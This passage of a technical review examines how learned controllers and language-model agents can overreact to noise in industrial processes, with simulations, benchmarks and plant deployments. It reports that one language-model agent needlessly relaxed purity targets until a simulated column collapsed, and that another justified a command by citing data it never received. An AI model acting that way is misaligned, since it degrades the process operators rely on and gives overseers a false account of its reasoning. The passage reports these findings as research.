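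After the plant installed both the algorithm and the chart, the standard deviation of the viscosity fell by 35%, and almost no product failed its specification later in production. Plant staff gave the new system much of the credit, but they also credited other engineering work done at the same time, so the 35% does not measure the effect of automatic adjustment alone. The result still counts against Kacker and Zhang's view that control charts have no place in on-line control, because the algorithm corrected the drift while the chart revealed faults that people could repair.

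### How much of the variation is predictable?

An optimizer needs an estimate of *q*, or of something equivalent, before it can choose a sensible gain. Using a gain of 0.2 on a process with no drift raises the variance by 11%, whereas making no adjustments to a drifting process lets the variance grow for as long as the drift continues. This is a good argument for a small default gain, though not for a large one.

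The estimate takes a lot of data because slow drift looks much like noise. One common test compares each change between readings with the next change. In pure noise, the correlation between successive changes is −0.5. With *q* at 0.05 it is −0.49, and a few dozen readings are too few to tell the two apart. Chen and Elsayed recommend 300 to 500 readings before deciding whether to control a process whose average jumps about once in a hundred runs. On the column, that many five-minute readings would take one or two days. The TSMC furnace produced its 175 readings in seven weeks, so at that pace they would take about three to five months.

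Even variation that is not noise may be hard to predict. Chen and Elsayed estimated that noise accounted for about half of the variance in the furnace's oxide thickness, which left nearly half for a perfect controller to remove. Their moving average removed 8%. By their estimate, the process average jumped about once every four runs, so it often jumped again before the moving average caught up. If jumps of about the same size as the noise came only once in 50 or 100 runs, the same method would remove more than 35% of the average squared error.

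A running controller makes the estimate even harder. Under the best possible control, the remaining errors are independent, as Vander Wiel and colleagues show for their algorithm. Anyone who looked only at the viscosity of the controlled polymer might conclude that the process was stable and stop adjusting the catalyst, and the drift would return. To detect the drift, an optimizer has to subtract the effect of its past adjustments from the readings, which requires an accurate estimate of the process gain.

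## How could a learned optimizer come to chase noise?

How strongly a learned optimizer reacts depends on the simulated plant it trained on, the readings it receives and the reward, and it usually has no separate "correction gain" setting. A mistake in any of those three can produce a policy that overreacts. The optimizer can also start overreacting later, when it compares trial results, fits a model to plant records, keeps learning in service or shares the plant with another optimizer. Simple arithmetic gives the exact effect of each mistake on an idealized process. The evidence on trained controllers comes mostly from simulations and robots, and it does not show how often these faults occur in factories.

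### A simulator with too little noise

Suppose the methanol column is stable, but its database stores a moving average of the last ten readings. Successive entries share nine of their ten readings, so their correlation is 0.9 even though the raw readings are independent. Over fewer than ten entries, the record looks like pure drift.

If a developer fits a simulator to this record and adds a little sensor noise, the simulator's drift-to-noise ratio, *q*, might be 0.5. The best gain for that simulator, λ = 0.5, would raise the variance of the real, stable column by 33%. Without the added noise, training would favour full correction, which would double the variance.

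The mistake does less harm on a column that really drifts. If the true *q* is 0.05 and smoothing hides nine-tenths of the noise variance, the simulator again has a *q* of 0.5. The resulting policy gives an output variance of 1.40σ², which is 12% above the minimum of 1.25σ². Overestimating the noise variance tenfold raises the output variance about as much (to 1.41σ²), because the policy then removes drift too slowly.

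In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in simulation to balance a five-tonne loader on its two front wheels. Controllers trained without sensor noise did not perform reliably on the real machine. The team therefore added random noise to the simulated measurements, at a level chosen for each task, and varied the machine's balance point and inertia between training episodes. The paper gives no failure rate and does not say whether the controllers failed by overreacting, so it is better evidence for training with noise than for the claim that controllers trained without it chase noise. A factory could do the equivalent by recording raw readings while nobody changes the inputs, then adding the same amount of scatter to the simulated measurements.

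### A policy that uses only the latest reading

If the water content on the column reads 0.10 points too high, the cause could be noise of two standard deviations or a real shift. A policy that receives only this reading has to respond the same way in both cases.

How much this matters depends on what the policy outputs. If it outputs a change to the current setpoint, the setpoint serves as a memory because it contains all the earlier corrections. The policy is then equivalent to the moving-average rule with a fixed λ. If the policy instead calculates each setpoint from the last reading alone, it has no memory and behaves like Rule 3 of the funnel with a smaller correction.

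Suppose such a policy always offsets half of the last miss, measured from the target. On a stable process it raises the variance by 33%, as the ordinary rule does with a λ of 0.5. But when the process shifts by three units and stays there, the ordinary rule eventually removes the whole shift, whereas the memoryless policy leaves the output two units off target because its correction lasts only as long as the miss does.

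In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) write the rate at which a policy's action changes as the policy's sensitivity times the sum of the real rate of change and the rate at which the noise changes. With one sensor, therefore, making the policy less sensitive to noise also makes it less sensitive to the process. Several sensors help if real changes have a recognizable pattern. For example, wetter methanol should raise both the analyser reading and the temperature near the top of the column, so a jump in the analyser reading alone is more likely to be noise.

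The usual remedy is to give the policy past data as well as the current measurements. Lorentz and colleagues supplied past measurements and the policy's own previous commands. Bloor and colleagues describe a polymerization reactor controller whose developers added past data to its inputs to cope with delays. They also describe a bioprocess policy built on a recurrent network, which carries an internal summary of past inputs from one step to the next. Filtering the measurements before they reach the policy also works, but it delays the response, and delay lowers the gain at which the loop becomes unstable.

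A record of past outputs doesn't help a controller whose model ignores it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Process Control with Application in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Li, Du and Jiang (2021) tested a controller that assumes each output will equal the last output plus the effect of the latest input change. Under that assumption, the best move is to correct for the full deviation of the last output from the target, as in Rule 2 of the funnel. In their simulated etching process, the controller did about as well as a conventional one that had been given the true model. But the test could not have exposed the weakness of this assumption, because the simulated disturbance was so close to a pure random walk that full correction comes within 2% of the lowest possible variance.

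### A reward that puts no price on movement

A reward based on squared error discourages noise-chasing, because copied noise makes the errors larger, but the effect is weak. With *q* at 0.05, doubling the gain from its best value of 0.2 raises the output variance by only 6%, while the typical adjustment grows from 0.22σ to 0.46σ. The variance estimated from one simulated day of five-minute readings is accurate to within about 8%, so a training program that compares single days could easily miss the difference.

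The random actions tried during training can also add jitter. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) explains that some of these rapid, unrealistic control signals happen to score well, so the policy learns to reproduce them, and sensor noise on a real robot then amplifies them. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), maximizing reward in short time steps also tends to produce bang-bang control, in which the input jumps between its extremes.

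Developers usually respond by charging for movement. Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the reward

*r* = performance − β|*u* − *u*₋₁| − γ*u*²

where *u* is the present input, *u*₋₁ is the previous one, and β and γ set the prices. The β term charges for each change. The γ term charges for the size of the input, so it also discourages the policy from holding a large correction that a drifting process needs. Their agent adjusts the gains of a PID controller at every step, and the reward puts no direct price on changing those gains. It could therefore still retune in response to noise, within fixed limits, as long as the input itself moved little.

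The form of the penalty matters too. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) warns that rapid switching wears out valves and dampers for minimal gain, and considers penalizing either the size of each move or the logarithm of one plus the size. Under the first formula, ten moves of 0.1 and a single move of 1 both incur a total penalty of 1.0. Under the second, the ten small moves incur 0.95 and the single move incurs 0.69. The logarithm therefore favours one large change over many small ones, which suits a process that is mostly stable and occasionally shifts.

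A policy can meet its main goal long before it stops moving too much. After about 250 rounds of training, the loader could balance, but it used large commands. Lorentz and colleagues continued training to round 600, by which time the penalties for large and abrupt commands had levelled off. They found that smoothing the commands with a simple filter further improved the behaviour of the controller that also tracked a target speed.

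Penalizing movement also suppresses some useful corrections. *Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, found that removing the penalty made the robots better at following their target motions but made their commands vary much more. Ahn and colleagues reduce this conflict by starting the penalty at zero and raising it steadily, so that the policy learns the task first and then learns to do it smoothly. They apply the penalty directly to the policy's training objective because earlier researchers had found that including it in the reward can increase oscillation when rewards are rare. They also prove that penalizing differences between successive actions limits how much the policy's actions can differ between any two states that lead to the same next state. Their experiments support the hypothesis that this makes a policy less sensitive to sensor noise.

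### Picking the best of several noisy results

Suppose an optimizer tries ten boil-up settings on the column, one per shift, and compares the energy cost per tonne. Each result has a random error with a standard deviation of 2%. If all ten settings are equally good, the one with the lowest measured cost will look about 3% cheaper than it is, because the lowest of ten normally distributed results is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true value. The plant saves nothing by adopting that setting. If the optimizer repeats the comparison, there is a 90% chance that a different setting will look cheapest and the optimizer will switch the plant to it.

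The more settings an optimizer compares, the more the best measured result exaggerates how good that setting is. The average exaggeration is 0.56 standard deviations of the noise with two settings and about 2.5 with a hundred. Testing each setting four times and averaging the results halves the exaggeration.

When the settings do differ and each has been tested the same number of times, the apparent winner is still the best guess, but its measured lead tends to be exaggerated. The simplest remedy is to retest the winner alongside the current setting and judge the gain from the new results alone. The same exaggeration occurs when software searches a fitted model for the best setpoints, because the search favours setpoints where the model happens to overestimate the savings. It also occurs when a developer trains ten policies and installs the one with the highest score.

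Some optimizers estimate the slope of the cost from small trial moves and then step downhill. Near the best operating point the true slope approaches zero, so noise increasingly determines the direction of the step. Bunin, François and Bonvin (2013), in *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization Schemes*, simulated this on a mathematical problem with two inputs and three constraints. They added random errors to the slopes, capped at a percentage of the steepest slope assumed possible, and summed the losses over 1,000 steps. For modifier adaptation, a common method, the total loss was 68 without noise, 67 with errors of up to 10%, 102 with up to 30% and 550 with up to 50%. In the last case the optimizer got stuck at a constraint and never came near the best point.

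When the method took the size of the errors into account and preferred moves that would help for every plausible slope, the loss at 30% fell to 77. At 50%, the optimizer still got stuck, with a loss of 470. Each figure comes from a single run, and Bunin and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from them. They give three choices for when no move is sure to help: stop, make extra trial moves to measure the slope better, or go ahead with less certainty. They consider stopping the least attractive choice for a plant that will run for a very long time, because a small remaining loss adds up.

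### Learning from the records of a controlled plant

Most plants have years of data, but somebody was controlling the plant while the database recorded it. Let *d* be a disturbance, *u* the operators' correction and *y* the resulting error, with

*y* = *u* + *d*

Suppose the output error is *y* = *u* + *d*, where *u* is the operators' input and *d* is a disturbance. One unit of input therefore raises the output by one unit. If skilled operators cancel 80% of each disturbance, then *u* = −0.8*d* and the remaining error is *y* = 0.2*d*, which equals −0.25*u*. A regression of *y* on *u* estimates the effect of the input as −0.25, when the true effect is +1.

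More data of this kind would only reinforce the wrong answer. On the methanol column, the records might show high reflux on the days with the wettest methanol, because operators raise the reflux when the methanol is wet. An optimizer that relied on the regression would cut the reflux in response to wet methanol. In the example, an optimizer set to remove 20% of the error at each step would instead increase it by 80%.

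In real records, operators usually also move inputs for unrelated reasons, such as a change of product. If these moves make up 60% of the variance of *u*, the regression gives an effect of 0.5. The sign is now right, and the model might pass a casual check. But 0.5 is half the input's true effect, so the optimizer makes every correction twice as large as intended.

This bias is well established. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) cites a proof that most standard algorithms in one large family of model-fitting methods give biased estimates on such data. *Closed-Loop Koopman Operator Approximation* (2023) reduces the bias by accounting for the controller and treating the setpoint, rather than the controller's output, as the system's input. This requires the setpoint to change for reasons unrelated to the noise, so it would not work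 on the records of an optimizer that chose its setpoints in response to noisy readings.

A more general remedy is to add small random moves to the input and record them. The engineer then compares how *y* and *u* each vary with the random moves alone, which are unrelated to the disturbance. In the example this recovers the true effect of +1. If the random moves have a tenth of the variance of the disturbance, about 1,000 readings give a standard error of 0.1. Collecting them would take three and a half days on the column. The old regression would still give −0.08, even with the random moves added.

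*Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (Al-Tawaha, Jin and Aljanaideh, 2026) proves that this technique removes the bias for linear processes, even when the engineer does not know how the existing controller works. The error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of readings. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed noise and a controller that uses only past outputs. The paper also shows that some controllers keep a plant stable but make the test moves much less informative, so the engineer needs more data.

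### Re-estimating the process while controlling it

When an optimizer keeps refitting its model in service, good control removes the information that the model needs. Control engineers have known since the 1970s and 1980s that this can cause bursting, in which a controller works well for a long time, briefly produces large errors and then recovers. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) explains bursting with an example from a 1985 paper by Anderson.

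Suppose each output equals half the previous output plus the input plus noise, and the target output is 1. The controller sets the input to θ₂ − θ₁ × (last output) and keeps adjusting θ₁ and θ₂ as data arrive. Any pair in which θ₂ is 0.5 larger than θ₁ holds the output at 1 on average, but how the controller reacts to a deviation differs greatly from pair to pair.

| θ₁ | θ₂ | What remains of a deviation one step later | Output variance |
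|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Nothing | σ² |
| 1.4 | 1.9 | 90%, with the opposite sign | 5.3σ² |
| 1.6 | 2.1 | 110%, with the opposite sign | No limit |

While the output stays close to 1, the readings contain little information about which pair is right, so noise can slowly push the estimates down the table. When the estimates approach the last row, the output starts to swing. The swings provide the information needed to bring the estimates back to sensible values. The process then settles, and the estimates begin to drift again.

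For simple linear systems, the review describes proofs that the controller's parameters stay bounded if the target moves enough compared with the disturbances. The proofs also show that, without enough movement, the parameters grow without limit for some systems and disturbances. In a simulated example in *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023), an estimate drifted while the input carried little information, and errors grew each time an informative input arrived.

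These results concern controllers with a few parameters. According to the review, bursting can occur in any system that is identified and controlled at the same time, but it is a conjecture that a large neural network would burst in the same way if developers refit it every night.

One remedy is to keep the process moving slightly with test signals, which constantly adds some variation. Other remedies restrict the learning: the software can ignore small errors when it updates the model, confine the parameters to a fixed range or pull them back towards default values. *Exponentially Stable Adaptive Control Under Semi-PE Condition* (2022) points out that such measures keep the parameters bounded but do not guarantee that the parameters converge to the right values without informative data. The remedy in the 2023 paper is to pull the parameters towards an estimate made before the optimizer entered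 service. This prevents the slow wandering, but the model also adapts less to real changes, such as an ageing catalyst.

### Several optimizers reacting to one another

Two optimizers can each be well tuned and still overcorrect together. For example, both might respond to the water content of the methanol, one by adjusting the reflux and the other by adjusting the boil-up. If each corrects half of the miss, together they correct all of it. On a stable process, the variance is then 2σ², instead of the 1.33σ² that either would produce alone. With four such optimizers, the combined correction is twice the miss (λ = 2), and the variance grows without limit.

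Optimizers with separate targets interact less, unless they are aggressive. Suppose each input moves its own product by one unit and the other product by 0.6 units in the same direction. If both optimizers use a λ of 0.5, the interaction raises the variance of each product only slightly, from 1.33σ² to 1.39σ². If both correct fully, it raises the variance from 2σ² to 3.1σ².

Learning makes the interaction harder to detect. Suppose one optimizer quickly cancels half of every change that another makes. The second optimizer would learn that its input has half its true effect, so it would make its moves twice as large. This works until somebody switches the first optimizer off, which doubles the second one's actual λ. *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (2017) noted that the classical literature on fitting models to plant data lacked a theory for such systems of interacting controllers.

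A language-model agent's inconsistent answers can also disturb neighbouring controllers. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, model a network of connected processes, each with a conventional fast controller and a language model that occasionally changes the controller's goals or settings. If the model's errors are limited in size and the fast controller is not too sensitive to its settings, the disturbance they cause to the input is limited too. Du and Chan present their stability argument as a template for designers rather than a theorem. The disturbance would still reach a neighbouring optimizer as a change in its own process, and the optimizer might respond to it.

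The obvious precautions are to give each output to only one optimizer, to let one controller handle strongly linked inputs together, or to make one optimizer much slower than the other so that it acts only after the faster one has settled. The arithmetic for two optimizers is certain, but it is conjecture that plants with several learned optimizers have this problem in practice.

### What a well-trained policy can do

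None of these mechanisms is inevitable. On a drifting process, a policy that has a memory and trains on realistic noise with a squared-error reward is rewarded for approximating the moving-average rule with the best λ. It can also learn patterns that the rule does not cover.

Li and colleagues' other controller, which repeatedly fits a model and uses it to choose the next input, is an example. They tested it on simulated chip polishing, in which the removal rate fell by 17 units per run on top of random noise. A moving-average controller lags behind a steady decline by the decline per run divided by λ, so even full correction (λ = 1) leaves the rate 17 units too low. The learned controller estimated the decline and allowed for it. Its average squared error was between 671 and 681, against a minimum of 671 set by the noise, and its total cost was lower than that of a moving-average controller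 that had the correct process parameters. However, the developers had specified the form of the learned controller's model. A conventional controller that also estimated the trend would probably have done as well.

*To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) examines when learning can help at all, comparing learned policies with model predictive control (MPC) on the simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. In one version, small random disturbances affected the whole system. None of the five policies trained with the better of two algorithms beat MPC, even though a controller that knew every disturbance in advance would have reduced the penalty being minimized by 88% on average. That figure makes learning look promising, but it depends on predicting random disturbances, which nobody can do. The result was the same on a simulated chemical reactor, where MPC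 had time to compensate for errors in its model.

The result changed when the cart ran on an uneven track with friction that the MPC model left out. These forces depended on the cart's state, so a policy could learn them. All five policies trained with one algorithm beat MPC, with an average cost of 96 against 104. Training with the other algorithm failed to converge.

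## What have tests and working plants shown so far?

Test results are mixed on whether learned controllers overreact to noise. When measurements are noisy, some learned controllers move their inputs more than conventional controllers do, and others move them less. Language-model agents have mostly kept processes less steady than conventional controllers have. Two chemical companies report that learned optimizers save steam in working plants, but their reports don't include figures showing whether the processes became more or less variable.

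The cleanest test would run a stable process with realistic noise, once with the controller on and once with it off, and compare the output variance. No study described here does exactly that. Most change a setpoint or suddenly disturb the process, and some also add noise. They usually report the output error, summed or averaged over the run. Some also report input movement, the total distance a valve or rudder travels. A controller that reacts to noise moves its input a great deal without reducing the error.

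### Reinforcement learning against conventional controllers

In a simulation of an underwater vehicle steered by a rudder, the conventional PID controller reacted most to noise (Sarhadi, 2025, *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*). The learned controller in the comparison used DDPG, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The easier test was a small turn without noise. The harder one was a 20-degree turn with limits on the rudder, a sudden disturbance after 15 seconds, and measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 from 20 seconds onwards.

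| Controller | Rudder movement, calm test | Rudder movement, rough test | Squared error, rough test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow PID | 20 | 95,700 | 1,320 |
| Fast PID, adapted to the rudder's limits | 60 | 96,100 | 1,260 |
| Reinforcement learning | 371 | 34,700 | 1,690 |
| MPC | 23 | 212 | 1,300 |
| MPC, adapted to the rudder's limits | 23 | 102 | 1,290 |

In the rough test, the PID controllers moved the rudder nearly three times as far as the learned controller did. The derivative part of a PID controller responds to how fast the error changes, so it reacts strongly to rapidly changing noise. Sarhadi notes that filtering the measurements would reduce the problem.

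The learned controller still moved the rudder at least 160 times as far as either version of MPC, and it had the largest error. One likely reason for the extra movement is that the MPC objective penalized changes in the rudder command, while the learned controller's reward penalized only the heading error and, lightly, the size of the command. The result therefore supports penalizing movement, whichever kind of controller a plant uses.

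The exact ratios are less reliable because Sarhadi ran the learned controller in Python and the others in MATLAB. Noise drawn independently at each time step causes more movement when the steps are shorter, so any difference in step length between the two programs would distort the comparison.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025) tested four reinforcement-learning algorithms against a conventional controller called LQI, which engineers calculate from the exact equations of the process. All five controllers minimized the same penalty, which counted errors and the size of the input but not how much the input changed. The researchers ran one of the test processes, two masses joined by a spring, first without noise and then with measurement noise and outside disturbances.

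| Controller | Input movement, calm | Input movement, noise and disturbances | Increase | Squared error, noise and disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQI (conventional) | 46 | 106 | 60 | 6.5 |
| DDPG | 21 | 109 | 88 | 8.5 |
| TD3 | 11 | 43 | 32 | 9.0 |
| PPO | 22 | 81 | 58 | 7.5 |
| TD-MPC2 | 19 | 87 | 67 | 8.0 |

With noise and disturbances, three of the four learned controllers moved the input less than LQI did, though all four had larger errors. But the learned controllers had also moved the input much less than LQI in the calm test, so the increase from that test is a better measure of how strongly each controller reacted to the noise and disturbances. Input movement increased more for DDPG and TD-MPC2 than for LQI, about as much for PPO, and only about half as much for TD3.

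On a simulated chemical reactor with a noise standard deviation of 0.20, TD3 again did best, keeping the output within the narrowest range, while TD-MPC2 let it vary more. Agyei and colleagues attribute this to TD3's two separate estimates of how good each action is. TD3 also adds small random changes to the actions it evaluates during training, which discourages a policy from relying on one very precise action. This could also explain the result, and the tests do not show which feature was responsible.

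The gain margins measured in the spring test are more worrying for factories. A gain margin is how much stronger the effect of the input can become before the loop turns unstable. With the learned controllers, the loop became unstable after an increase of between 18% and 39%. LQI could tolerate a more than tenfold increase, and Sarhadi says the usual aim is to tolerate at least a doubling. In a real plant, the effect of an input can easily differ from what was assumed by more than the learned controllers could tolerate. At General Electric's polymer plant, the researchers eventually concluded that the catalyst was twice as strong as the staff's rule of thumb assumed.

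Reinforcement learning can also produce a controller that adjusts very little. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a reactor whose feed temperature varied randomly around 66 °C, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 °C. They trained a policy to set a valve based on the temperatures of the reactor and its cooling jacket. For comparison, they fitted a neural network to the best valve settings for steady conditions.

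When the policy and the network received the same readings, the policy's output varied by about 0.005 and the network's by about 0.05, on a scale from 0 (valve closed) to 1 (fully open). The policy also earned a slightly better average reward (−0.84 against −0.90) with about half the variance, even though the reward did not penalize valve movement.

The randomness in this test was a real disturbance rather than sensor noise, but a controller had little need to respond to it. At the simulated flow rate, material stays in the reactor for about 16 minutes on average, so most quick changes in the feed temperature cancel out. The policy had trained on such changes, whereas the network had learned only from steady conditions. This probably explains why the policy reacted less, and it fits the earlier argument for training on realistic noise. The test does not show how the policy compares with a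 well-tuned PID loop, because the baseline was a neural network.

A third controller held the jacket at a fixed temperature and earned −3.23. This seems to count against leaving the process alone, although some of the loss may have come from a setpoint that was slightly wrong throughout. Zhuo and colleagues had calculated the setpoint for a feed at 65.4 °C, but the feed averaged 66.0 °C. A single correction to the setpoint would have fixed this error.

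### Language models in simulated plants

Rosenthal's language-model agent, which sets the purity targets of a simulated distillation column, did badly when the right decision was to leave the targets alone. The tests covered 16 operating points, with sudden changes in the flow or composition of the feed. Model predictive control (MPC) adjusted the column to meet the agent's targets, or the original targets in the comparison runs. At the 95th percentile, a bad run, the accumulated purity error was 3.90 with the agent and 0.38 without it.

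A second language model, Nemotron-3-Super, increased errors less, to 1.7 to 2 times those of MPC alone. The original agent did help when the column started far from its targets, reducing the error from 162 to 59, probably because the simplified model inside MPC was inaccurate so far from normal operation.

Some of the failures closely resemble Rule 4 of the funnel experiment, in which the experimenter aims at the spot where the last marble stopped. After a 20% increase in feed flow, the agent treated the disturbed purity as the new target in 6 of 10 runs at one operating point. At another, it lowered its target as the purity fell in 5 of 10 runs, until the column collapsed.

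Rosenthal traced this to the prompt, which gave the model the goal of minimizing the error but did not make clear that the original specification still applied. One added instruction stopped the behaviour in all 20 repeat runs. At the first operating point, the median error fell from 6.40 to 0.126.

Rosenthal's safety check makes it possible to roughly compare results with and without the agent. Before each change, a program simulates the next 30 minutes and keeps the last accepted target if it predicts that the column will cross a limit. At the normal operating point, the original specification lay exactly on a safety limit, so after some disturbances the check blocked nearly everything, including proposals to keep the specification. This left the specification in force and the agent without influence. After a 20% drop in feed flow, blocking the agent in this way cut the median error from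 0.198 to 0.061.

The agent also made plain PID control worse. In four tests with different feed changes, PID errors were 1.8 to 8 times as large with the agent as with fixed targets. The agent left the targets alone when the column was undisturbed at its normal operating point, but in one undisturbed run at a different operating point, it immediately proposed relaxing the specification from 99% and 1% to 98% and 2%. The four tests used sudden feed changes rather than noisy readings, so they are evidence that the agent adjusts targets needlessly after a real disturbance, not that it reacts to noise. They are still the most direct evidence here that an optimizer can do harm by changing targets it should have left alone.

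Language models do not necessarily choose better gains either. In *Numbers Beat Words* (2026), a language model tuned the controller of a simulated reactor with a single control loop. The conventional method switches the input back and forth until the output oscillates steadily, then calculates the gains from the oscillation. Its accumulated error was 0.106, close to the best possible value of 0.102. The language model's error was 0.162, with the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

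In one paper, a simple language-model controller oscillated and drove both pumps to their limits on a plant with two interacting liquid levels, while the paper's own hybrid controller held both levels smoothly. According to the paper, a language model can contribute more when loops interact, because a single loop gives it nothing to reason about.

A strict checker can keep a language model close to a proven rule. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, trained a small model to heat and cool a simulated room. The rule it learned starts heating or cooling when the temperature leaves a band around the target, and does not switch direction at every small change inside the band. The model produced nearly the same temperatures as the rule. The larger model GPT-4o chose the same action as the rule in 93% of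 cases, but its temperatures often fluctuated irregularly.

The small model's steadiness comes partly from the design. The checker rejects any action that differs from the rule, and if the model's output still differs after repeated attempts, the software applies the rule's action. Wang and colleagues have therefore shown that a small model can imitate a sensible rule, which is useful if operators want to describe new rules in plain language. The test does not show that the model would avoid over-adjustment without the rule.

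### Language models on physical equipment

Physical tests have so far used small laboratory rigs and older language models. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested a language model on a laboratory kit with two heaters. They asked it to keep the heaters' average temperature at a target while a lasting disturbance affected the two unequally. The automation company ABB funds the researchers' laboratory. The table gives the average temperature error, weighted by time.

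| Controller | Physical kit | Simulated kit |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 1.29 |
| Two small Llama models | – | 1.88 and 2.12 |

Delay was one problem on the physical kit. The model planned in steps of 30 seconds but took 34 seconds on average to answer, and once took 73. Meanwhile the heaters kept running on the previous command, so the model's answer was based on temperatures that had already changed. The simulation avoided this problem because the researchers paused the heaters while the model worked, but PID still did better there.

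The models also misjudged the heaters. In one worked example, a model predicted a temperature rise of 3.7 degrees over 27 seconds, when the correct equations gave 0.5. A controller that overestimates its heater's effect tends to correct too little. The study does not report how far the heater settings moved, so it cannot show whether reacting to noise contributed to the errors. Vyas and Mercangöz do report that GPT-4o adjusted the heaters more smoothly than GPT-3.5 but had a larger error.

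In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) let GPT-4o run a miniature greenhouse, a box about half a metre wide with a 100-watt heater, a fan and a live plant. The basic version received the greenhouse's current temperature, the target and the room temperature, but no earlier readings to help it recognize noise. Its prompt stressed that the greenhouse temperature should match the target "exactly".

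Even so, the basic version followed the target reasonably well. It used only a few heater settings, and the temperature was fairly smooth. Other versions could test settings on a predictive model before choosing one. They used a wider range of settings, and some kept oscillating after nearly reaching the target. Better predictions did not reliably reduce the error, and no version was best at both accuracy and economy.

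In one case, a version of the model that was supposed to look up past experiments failed to retrieve the data. The greenhouse was at 28.4 °C, the target was 31.0 °C and the room was at 22.6 °C. The model turned the heater to 75% but also switched on the fan, which blows in cooler air. Its written reason cited historical data it had never received. A person reading that reason could easily spot the mistake, but would have to read it before the command took effect to catch it in time.

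*Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) compared three kinds of controller on a greenhouse of this type. MPC had the lowest error. The best language-model version had nearly as low an error but used the heater and fan more. The reinforcement-learning controller trained in simulation and ran unchanged on the real greenhouse, because further training there had not improved it. Total heater and fan use measures energy, not how much a controller changes its settings, so a controller that switched the heater constantly could score the same as one that held it steady.

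### Can language models recognize measurement noise?

An agent that changes settings needs to know whether its last change helped. *Φ-Bench* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) offers some evidence on this from outside manufacturing. The benchmark tests whether language models can improve the software that trains and runs language models. One of its tasks has a similar structure to plant optimization. The agent changes settings, runs a resource-intensive trial, receives a noisy score and decides what to change next.

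In that task, the agents had to improve a small language model's text predictions within a fixed computing budget. The score was the number of bits needed per byte of text, so lower was better. The researchers examined the records of three agents in detail.

Claude Opus 5 estimated how much its measurements varied and focused on changes that stood out from that variation. When a new learning-rate schedule worsened the score from 1.3646 to 1.3932, Claude checked that both runs had used the same random seed and number of steps. It concluded that the difference was real and tried a schedule based on the opposite idea, which improved the score to 1.3248. Another change seemed to slow training. Claude found that the change had forced the software to recompile, repeated the comparison under equal conditions and kept the change.

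Qwen3.7-Max followed good practice by changing one setting at a time, but many of the resulting differences were no larger than the measurement noise. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often changed several settings at once, so its results could not show which one had mattered. Both tended to attribute whatever happened next, good or bad, to their latest change. In a plant, an optimizer that did this would keep some settings and reverse others because of noise.

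The evidence is limited to one task and three models, and Ding and colleagues list broader measurement as future work. Still, it suggests that some language models can check for noise before acting. A training run is easier to test than a plant because an agent can repeat the run with the same random seed, while a distillation column never gets exactly the same feed and weather twice.

### Reinforcement learning at ENEOS Materials

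The longest-running deployment described here is at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes it. Rehana Begg, editor in chief of the trade magazine Machine Design, based the article on a conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, the automation company that worked with ENEOS on the project, hosted the conference and supported the article.

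The controller runs a purification tower where operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS deliberately chose a task that PID and more advanced conventional control had not fully solved, and left alone the loops that already worked well. The choice fits the simulations by Schulte and colleagues, in which learning helped when the conventional controller's model had left out something predictable.

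ENEOS and Yokogawa built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy on it. Engineers examined the policy's actions and trained it further if its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months the policy only recommended settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system.

The policy controlled the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Over the following year it kept working through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and daily changes in the feed. According to the article, it used about 40% less steam than manual control. It has been in routine service for more than four years, within fixed limits and with the plant's ordinary alarms and shutdown systems still active.

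This is good evidence that a learned controller can run part of a chemical plant for years without obvious trouble, since the operators would probably have noticed if it had been badly unstable. The results are much weaker evidence about whether the controller added variation, because a controller can make a process less steady without producing any bad product.

Suppose the product limits were five standard deviations from the average and a laboratory tested the product every hour. If the controller doubled the variance, the limits would be only about 3.5 standard deviations away. If the results were independent and normally distributed, the chance of at least one off-specification result in 35 days (840 tests) would still be only about 29%. A plant could therefore easily go 35 days without an off-specification result even though the variance had doubled.

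The steam saving also does not show whether the policy made the level and purity steadier, because steam use depends mainly on how the tower runs on average. A policy that recovers more waste heat could save steam while making the level or the purity less steady. But the policy may have made them steadier. Operators who adjust two valves every 15 minutes have up to 96 chances a day to react to noise, and the policy may have improved on them partly by moving the valves less.

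The article gives no figures for valve movement, or for variation in level or purity, before or after the change. It also does not give the dates of the manual operation used for comparison, so a reader cannot tell whether the feed, production rate and weather were similar. Operators can switch the policy off, but the article does not report how often they have done so since the first 35 days.

### Operator advice at Evonik Oxeno

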